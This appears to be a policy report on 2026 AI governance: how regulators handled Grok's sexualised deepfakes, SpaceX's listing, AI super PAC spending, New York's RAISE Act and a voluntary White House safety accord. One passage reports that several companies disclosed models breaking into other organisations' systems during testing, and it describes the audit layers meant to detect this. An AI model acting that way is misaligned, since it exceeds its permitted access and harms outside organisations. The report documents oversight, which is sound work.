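| US Justice Department | None known against the company | Criminal prosecution | No known case |
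| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Compliance letter to X and others, May | Fine of up to $53,088 per violation, from 19 May | No known case over the images |

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, which was the fastest remedy because a government can order a block without proving a breach in court. The Philippines also cut off access, then agreed to restore it once xAI promised to remove the editing tools, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. The bans probably influenced X, which announced its technical measures four days after the first ban, although Ofcom and California had also acted by then.

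Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was the first Western regulator to open a formal case. It can fine a company heavily and ask a court to block a site, but it must first publish provisional findings and let the company answer them. By mid-October it had published no provisional findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a fault that let unverified users see pornography, so officials set aside the part of the case about children's access and focused on illegal content.

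British law also limited the case. Ofcom's inquiry covers X, the site that spread the images, but not xAI, the developer that built the tool, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, gave other reasons for the inquiry's pace in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok's image tool did, and that Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

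The European Commission's Grok case is no slower than usual. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced provisional findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Grok case was ten months old that day. But Vergnolle sees it as a test of whether the DSA works at all, because it concerns more plainly illegal material than scam advertisements.

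American states acted at different speeds. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after opening an inquiry, according to *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (Intelligibberish, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later. They allege that the Musk companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. xAI, which had by then become SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it keeps adjusting its protections "as abusers change tactics" and that the people who make such images should face prosecution.

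Minnesota banned "nudification" tools outright, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026, *nudify*) has no sympathy for Musk or the tools, but thinks xAI is right that the ban is too broad to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### What federal agencies could have done

Federal agencies had early warning about Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, in August 2025, when fifteen groups asked them to investigate it. The lead group, the Consumer Federation of America, repeated the request on 5 January 2026 in *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026).

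The most obvious federal law was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the law immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent. Platforms were given until 19 May 2026 before they had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the FTC can now seek penalties from those that fail. In January 2026 the Justice Department could therefore prosecute people for publishing the images, but the FTC could not yet use the act to punish X for leaving them up.

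Other laws were available, though each had a weakness:

- Federal law already banned child sexual abuse images. To convict the company as well as the user, prosecutors would have had to prove what its staff knew.
- The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, much like the state laws that Virginia and Oregon used. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of it.
- X was under a 2022 FTC order after earlier privacy violations, and breaking an order does lead to fines. That order concerned users' data, however, and not what Grok drew.

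There is no public record of either agency using these powers against X or xAI over the images, though officials could be investigating privately. SpaceX told investors about inquiries from "regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and internationally". The US inquiries may include federal ones or may come only from states such as California.

The FTC did prepare to enforce the new removal duty. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen large platforms, including X, to remind them of the deadline, according to FOX 5 DC's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC (2026) began enforcement on schedule and opened a website for complaints. A day later it warned 12 "nudify" websites that they were breaking the law, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

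The FTC may have spared the company behind the biggest scandal when it went after obscure websites, but the act also makes X harder to pursue. It punishes a platform for having no removal process or for ignoring a valid request, but does not forbid anyone to offer a tool that makes such images. A small site with no process is in breach from the first day, whereas a case against X would need victims whose valid requests X had failed to meet.

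### The June offering

SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI, which already owned X, at $250 billion. xAI therefore made up a fifth of the combined company's value, and any penalty over Grok would fall on all of the combined company's shareholders.

The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. SpaceX sold about 555 million of them at $135 each and raised $75 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to RTTNews' *SpaceX commences trading on Nasdaq after record $75 billion IPO*. The shares closed the first day 19% higher, at $160.95, raising the company's value above $2 trillion. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) describes a portion of the offering for small investors in Europe, so some Europeans bought shares in a company that the Commission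 was investigating.

SpaceX's registration statement warned that inquiries into Grok's images could lead to lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", Reuters reported in April. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), the version of the report carried by The Star, notes that it was unclear whether a ban would apply to all of SpaceX or just xAI. The company also listed Grok's "Spicy" mode, which allows more explicit content, as a risk that might bring enforcement actions, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk*.

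SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is about 0.7% of what the offering raised. SpaceX's investors, unlike Alibaba's, knew that governments were investigating. A federal case in May would have given them less new information than the same case against a company that had not disclosed such investigations, and would probably have affected the price less.

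SOC Investment Group questioned whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for a fall in value and disclosed the result. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group was waiting to see whether SEC staff had raised the same question. The SEC normally publishes its comments no sooner than 20 business days after it clears a registration statement, so people who bought in the offering had to decide without them.

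### Faster entry to the indexes

Nasdaq had also changed the rules for joining the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on its exchange. Newly listed companies had usually waited about three months, but the new "fast entry" rule lets a company join after 15 trading days if it is big enough to rank among the index's 40 largest members. A company that listed on 12 June could therefore join in early July.

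The waiting period gave investors time to settle on a price, and bad news time to come out, before index funds had to buy. Under the faster rule, those funds buy while insiders typically still cannot sell. If a regulator waits until after an offering to avoid upsetting the market, it now has only about three weeks before the funds' savers are exposed to possible losses. Nasdaq made this change as the owner of an index, so it is not an example of regulatory forbearance. But Nasdaq also earns money from listings, which gave it good commercial reasons to please a company of this size.

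### Did the offering hold federal agencies back?

No email, testimony or leak has shown that any federal official delayed a case against X or xAI because of the share sale. The argument that one did depends on timing, which fits poorly because the FTC gained its power over removals only 24 days before trading began. That is too short for even an eager agency to collect victims' complaints, check them and sue. The FTC's weak statutory powers are enough to explain why it took no public action under the Take It Down Act before the listing.

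They explain less about the Justice Department, which could use criminal law from the start, or about the FTC's wider power over deceptive practices. They also explain less with each month after June. If officials had only been waiting for the offering to finish, a case might have followed in the summer or autumn, and none is known. Someone who still blames the offering could answer that officials were also protecting the new shareholders, and that a standard 180-day lock-up would not have ended until about 9 December.

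Musk's ties to Trump offer a more direct motive. Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election and then led Trump's drive to cut federal spending. The two men fell out publicly in June 2025 but later made up. Sultan reports, citing a Wall Street Journal article, that in April 2026 the Justice Department refused to help Paris prosecutors who were investigating X and had summoned Musk for questioning. This was the federal decision that most clearly helped him. In its letter, the department called the case an attempt to regulate "a public square" in violation of the First Amendment.

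That reason applies to only part of the French investigation, which began with complaints about X's algorithms. By April it also covered suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images and the creation of sexual deepfakes, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). The First Amendment does not protect child abuse images, so American prosecutors could have offered help with that part and refused the rest.

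Even so, the refusal doesn't prove that officials were favouring Musk. The Trump administration had been fighting European rules on online speech for over a year, on behalf of Google and Meta as well as X, and Fortune (2026) wrote on the day Ofcom opened its case that it could inflame that dispute. Officials might have sent the same letter about a platform whose owner they disliked. Federal agencies had also sometimes scrutinised Musk's companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered xAI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children.

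The state cases are the best evidence that federal agencies could have done more. Virginia and Oregon relied largely on news reports and sued under laws similar to the FTC Act, so they needed neither secret evidence nor an unusual statute. Bonta acted within two weeks of the scandal, although California stood to collect income tax when SpaceX's employees there received taxable shares. But Bonta and the two attorneys general who sued are Democrats with their own reasons to confront Musk. Virginia and Oregon also had no apparent reason to protect the offering, yet did not sue until five months after it, so a federal agency that had not sued by then was not necessarily stalling.

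Of the four explanations, the administration's ties to Musk and its hostility to foreign rules on speech best account for the Justice Department's conduct, and the law's late start best accounts for the FTC's. The offering may also have made officials more cautious, but the events on record can be explained without it.

### Cases that moved around the listing

The French case sped up before the offering. In March the Paris prosecutors told the Justice Department and the SEC that they suspected Musk of stirring up the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before the June listing, AFP reported. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries* says they had noticed that Musk's posts celebrating Grok's image tools coincided with a jump in downloads. Musk did praise X's user growth at the time, but his posts could equally have been ordinary showmanship, and a scandal that gets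 a product banned in several countries is a risky way to raise a company's value. FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X* reports that the prosecutors opened a new stage of the investigation less than three weeks after Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. The SEC let the offering go ahead on time.

One American case against Musk did end that spring, though it was unrelated to Grok. It concerned his late disclosure in 2022 that he had been buying Twitter shares. The SEC had alleged that the delay saved him at least $150 million, and he settled for a fine of $1.5 million. The timing is unsurprising, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to clear up old cases. The share sale is a weaker explanation for the size of the fine, which was at most 1% of the alleged savings and looks lenient.

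X also asked the FTC on 15 May to end or change the 2022 privacy order, according to *EFF and Allies* (Budington, 2026), which urges the agency to refuse. The FTC invited public comments on 3 June, nine days before trading began (Tech Times, *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order*, 2026). Inviting comments is a routine step and did not itself grant X's request.

On 15 July, a month after the listing, the European Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act. dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) links the approval to a fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, before most of the images existed. The Commission's Grok investigation stayed open. Ofcom narrowed its case in October, four months after the listing, citing X's repairs.

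## AI money in the 2026 congressional elections

Part of Elon Musk's influence in Washington came from his spending on the 2024 election. In 2026, other AI executives and investors sought influence that didn't depend on friendship with a president by financing super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million, on races for 68 seats in Congress. The donors wanted to influence legislation rather than enforcement, but their spending can also limit what agencies enforce if it makes legislators afraid to pass laws.

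### The Fairshake method

The method came from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies financed for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Fairshake built up a very large fund, attacked candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and gave money to likely allies in both parties.

Fairshake's early targets included Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Three weeks before the primary, she learned that it planned to spend roughly $10 million against her, according to The New Yorker (2024). She had taken years to raise $30 million for her whole campaign. Porter lost, and so did Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio that November. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes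 sideways*). The following summer, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law the industry wanted. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. Both parties supported it, so it might have passed anyway, but investors in AI had watched these events.

A fund like this can influence politicians even if most of its money goes unspent. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) give an example in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. An interest group offers the stronger of two candidates $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Accepting puts her $2,000 ahead and refusing puts her $10,000 behind, so her decision is worth $12,000 to her. The weaker candidate faces the same threat. If he supports the group's policy, his opponent gets only $2,000 instead of $10,000,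 so his decision is worth $8,000 to him. The group pays $2,000 for as much support as $20,000 would buy without threats.

Candidates weigh that money against the votes they would lose by supporting an unpopular policy. In the model, the voter who decides the election chooses candidate A if

b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0

Here b is the voter's usual leaning towards A, and ε is an unpredictable swing. τ is how far each candidate supports the group's policy, W is the voter's opinion of that support (always negative), and m is the money spent for each candidate. Candidate A will back the policy until the votes she loses by doing so offset the votes she gains from the $12,000 difference in mA − mB. If the public dislikes the policy more, she will support it less in response to the same threat.

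Chamon and Kaplan checked their predictions against House elections from 1984 to 1990. Groups that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. Both patterns fit the theory, although campaign records can't show a threat that nobody had to carry out. The elections also predate super PACs, which are free of the legal contribution limits that capped what a group could threaten in the 1980s.

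The model has only one interest group, but in 2026 a legislator threatened by one AI network could hope for help from another. It also leaves out the possibility, which mattered that year, that money might not help the candidate who receives it.

### Two networks and Meta

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Smaller backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. It supports light regulation and a single national standard. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*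 (2026) reported that its mission statement promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and also "those who support that agenda", which suggests that the network planned from the start to target individual politicians.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, began some months later as a counterweight. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic disclosed that it gave $20 million, on condition that none of it went to elections. Even so, a nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026 the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million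 personally.

The two networks disagree less about regulation than their advertising suggests. Both want some rules, including protections for children, and they differ mostly over whether federal law should override state law. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC he could accept a federal override if the federal rules were comprehensive.

Meta set up its own committees for state politics, where legislators were passing most of the AI laws. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (2025) reported two of them in September 2025. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed four by June 2026, including two that together held $65 million and had not yet spent anything. Google joined Meta in backing another committee for California's legislative races. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) put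 AI groups' spending on state races at more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google. Most of the advertisements did not mention AI.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly and a former Palantir employee, had written the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Industry groups immediately asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). In October, Bores entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. In November, while Hochul was still considering the bill, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose him (Tech Brew, 2025).

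In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the whole act with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores that week. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, but Bores won back several provisions in negotiations (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). Hochul signed the act in December and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

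| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Banned | No ban |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours (Hochul had proposed 15 days) |
| Publishing a safety plan | Before releasing a model | Required, but not before release |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
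| Developers with the main duties | Defined by computing | Defined by annual revenue above $500 million |
| State office to monitor developers | None | Created |

The threat of attack ads may have influenced Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act. Someone who had seen the changes told Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Fox News quotes Bores describing the advertisement as "a message to the governor". The American Prospect reports that Ron Conway, the investor who had lobbied against California's SB 1047, was both a recent donor to Hochul and a backer of Leading the Future. Hochul's office said that donations had no effect on its decisions. Bores had also just held a fundraiser that brought her $250,000, so any influence from donations could have come from both sides.

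Intimidation and other explanations fit the timing about equally well. Companies had been lobbying for a veto since June, two months before Leading the Future existed. By December California had a law that the large developers could accept, and Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC argued that matching it would create a de facto national standard. If Hochul wanted to sign a bill without a fight, she could copy California's. The source who thought she was frightened was giving an impression, not reporting what she had said.

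Leading the Future came to support the amended act but kept campaigning against Bores. Newsday wrote that the group had not forgiven him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this primary, about two-fifths of their spending on all primaries. Sataua's totals are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million supporting Bores. Outside groups spent over $40 million in all, which made this the most expensive House primary of the year.

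Bores came second on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety, but Leading the Future had not attacked him. The attacks on Bores may not have caused his defeat, since his allies spent almost twice as much supporting him as his opponents spent opposing him. The attacks may have helped him, because they made him better known in a crowded field.

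Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law and that the spending was meant to send other candidates a message. Bores said in his concession statement that his opponents had wanted "to make people afraid to stand up to them". A legislator watching the race could have drawn a narrower lesson, that writing an AI safety bill is risky even if voting for one is not. That could still matter, because a bill needs a sponsor.

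### The retreat before November

Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats and finished with just over $20 million.

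Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI. Another possible explanation is that the network was saving its money to threaten members of the next Congress, as the iceberg theory would suggest. Both may be true, but the iceberg theory works only if politicians believe the group will spend the money. Leading the Future held back in close races that could decide control of Congress, which would make its later threats less believable.

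South Carolina was the main exception. Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a group that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her, though White puts the figure at $4.1 million. Graham said in a debate that "we need to build data centers", and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, named a website after "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that an advertisement against Graham claimed data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

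The money gave Andrews a line of attack, so the model's assumption that money always helps looks doubtful in this race. However, the money probably did not decide the election. Democrats also won Republican-held Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine, and AI money played little or no part in most of those races.

| Competitive race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
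| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), including Building the Future's money | – | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| North Carolina 1st, House | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | – | Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th, House | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
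| Alabama 2nd, House | – | $960,000 for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won six of these seven races, including the one in which Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First the Republican. The candidates' party explains the results much better than either network's money. In some races, including those in Alabama and Nebraska, the money also went to the candidates' primaries, where the networks got the result they wanted.

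### Two ways to count a win

Super PACs often advertise their candidates' win rates. A Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and two had yet to face voters. A spokesman told Axios that the network was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

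In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

The morning after the election, White also counted crypto and AI money together. Of twelve competitive races with a result, the industries' side had lost nine, with $74.7 million spent on losing candidates and $28.3 million on winners. These totals are weak evidence about AI money, because crypto groups had spent $64 million in Ohio alone, where Sherrod Brown won back a seat in the Senate. His win does hurt any group that copies Fairshake, because his earlier defeat had been its best evidence that opposing an industry ends careers.

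White's method tests whether money changes who wins, but not whether it changes what the winners do in office. She sees donations to safe candidates as a way to reward loyalty and inflate the success rate. But a representative with a safe seat can still give a donor access, and Chamon and Kaplan would expect a group that cares about one policy to give to likely winners anyway, because they will be the ones voting on it.

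Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although the company's president was one of the largest donors. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it too had backed several Republicans who lost.

### Lobbying continues between elections

AI companies are also spending much more on lobbying legislators directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled from a year earlier to $1.56 million, and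 OpenAI's nearly doubled to $1.02 million.

Anthropic has lobbied for some AI rules, and Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying totals don't measure pressure against regulation, because they include lobbying for it, but they do show that companies expected Congress to act. Members had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them intended to reduce harm.

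### What voters wanted

Public opinion was strongly against the industry. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building data centres in their community. On election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

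Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones helps explain why data centres, rather than model safety, became the election issue. A data centre's neighbours know they are affected and may blame it for their electricity bills, so they have good reason to organise. But a voter who opposes a local data centre may never have heard of the RAISE Act, so these results are not a mandate for any particular safety law.

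### Were legislators deterred?

The best available evidence on whether AI money deters legislators comes from bills they weakened or dropped, and from what they said about the money. When a legislator is too frightened to introduce a bill at all, there is no record of that decision.

New York is the strongest case for deterrence, despite the doubts described above. In Florida, House Speaker Daniel Perez refused in March 2026 to bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted. Leading the Future had funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor there. But Perez said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), and pressure from the president is enough to explain a Republican speaker's refusal. In Congress, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress saw "little energy" going into writing federal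 standards before the election. But Congress often avoids difficult bills in an election year, so the delay can't be attributed to super PACs.

Illinois is good evidence against deterrence. Its legislators passed an AI safety bill almost unanimously in the same election year (Fortune, 2026). The bill requires independent audits, which California's legislators had dropped, so it is stricter than the California law Hochul used as her model. The legislators voted before the primary, when the threat was less convincing, but Illinois's governor signed the bill in July, after Bores's defeat. Bores also kept speaking out after he lost. He, Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois bill, called for an independently verified agreement to slow the development of powerful models, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator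 Wiener's office.

Some Republicans moved towards regulation. Jon Husted had welcomed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop their electricity costs from reaching households and small businesses. AI-sceptic groups still spent more against him than against anyone else, and he lost to Brown. Senator Josh Hawley urged his party to refuse money from pro-AI committees because it came with conditions, according to AI Directory's summary of an interview with the Financial Times. The Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez predicted that AI money would "end up being toxic", Good Morning America reported.

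Congress also never passed preemption, the law the industry most wanted. This fits Chamon and Kaplan's observation that a large share of studies find no significant link between contributions and how legislators vote. They would reply that a threat can change votes without any contribution, which is plausible but makes their theory hard to disprove. On the public evidence, AI money may have helped weaken one state law and made sponsoring another less attractive. It did not stop legislators from regulating where voters and both parties wanted them to.

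### The new Democratic majorities

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027. Republican leaders had made preemption, or overriding state laws, their priority. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in July that it would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, co-chair of a House Democratic commission on AI, said then that both parties disliked "preempting with nothing". But he also pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a federal minimum for privacy. That leaves room for a bargain in which Congress sets national rules and states may go further.

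Democrats are more sceptical of the industry than Republicans, at least about data centres. On Newsweek's scale from one (sceptic) to five (booster), Democrats in the outgoing Congress averaged 1.97 on that issue and Republicans 3.64. But the industry also has allies in the new Democratic majority. By late October pro-AI groups had spent $11 million on Democrats, including more than $1 million on Ritchie Torres, who represents a safe seat in New York.

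The majorities can schedule hearings and demand documents without Republican votes. Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. The administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments, including an accord it signed with AI companies during the campaign. If Congress can't agree on binding rules, state legislators will continue to write most AI law. Meta set up its committees to influence those legislators' elections.

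## The White House accord of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His resignation made AI safety national news. The heads of three AI companies then called for slower development, and President Trump dismissed the idea. On 29 September, five weeks before the vote, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. The White House announced the first deadlines under it on 3 December, a month after the vote.

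### From a resignation to a signing

Coxon's post drew 165 million views, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency, according to Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the leading developers to agree on a slower pace. Each would let outside evaluators work in its offices, with their own badges and computers, to verify that it was keeping to the agreement. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as a suitable evaluator. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

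Elon Musk also wanted safety measures to catch up, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, playing down the danger and saying each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang had a commercial reason to object, since developers who train fewer models need fewer Nvidia chips.

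Trump sided with Huang and Zuckerberg. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he added that whoever wins with AI wins. In his view, the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

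About ten days later, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the accord to their conversation. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests before Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

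Two executives who had opposed a joint slowdown largely produced the government's response to the idea. Industry influence is rarely this well documented. But as far as anyone has reported, their draft did not replace a stricter plan. Trump had already weakened the pre-release reviews that officials considered in May, and he had rejected new rules two weeks before Zuckerberg began writing.

### What the companies promised

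Trump, Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The text is under 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which was Huang's and Zuckerberg's position.

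The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
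2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The clause on hacking responded to recent events. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. If this happened again under the accord, the company's controls should detect the break-in. If they didn't, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make sure the company fixed them. The accord would not require the company to tell anyone outside it about the incident.

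The four layers closely resemble the checks that American law requires listed companies to make on their accounts. Those checks date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Comparing the two systems shows what the accord lacks.

| | Accounts of a large listed company | AI models under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Federal law | A promise |
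| Standard the auditor applies | Public accounting and auditing rules | Controls that each company designs |
| Who sees the auditor's opinion | Anyone | The board committee |
| Who inspects the auditor | A public oversight board | No one |
| Penalty for executives who knowingly certify false reports | Up to 20 years in prison | None |

The accord also gives no one the power to stop a model's release. An auditor who thought a model dangerous could tell the board committee, but the committee would not have to act. OpenAI's 2025 settlement with California and Delaware goes further by letting the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halt a release.

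The signatories left room for binding rules in one sentence: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They said they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", but David Sacks treated it as the solution, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

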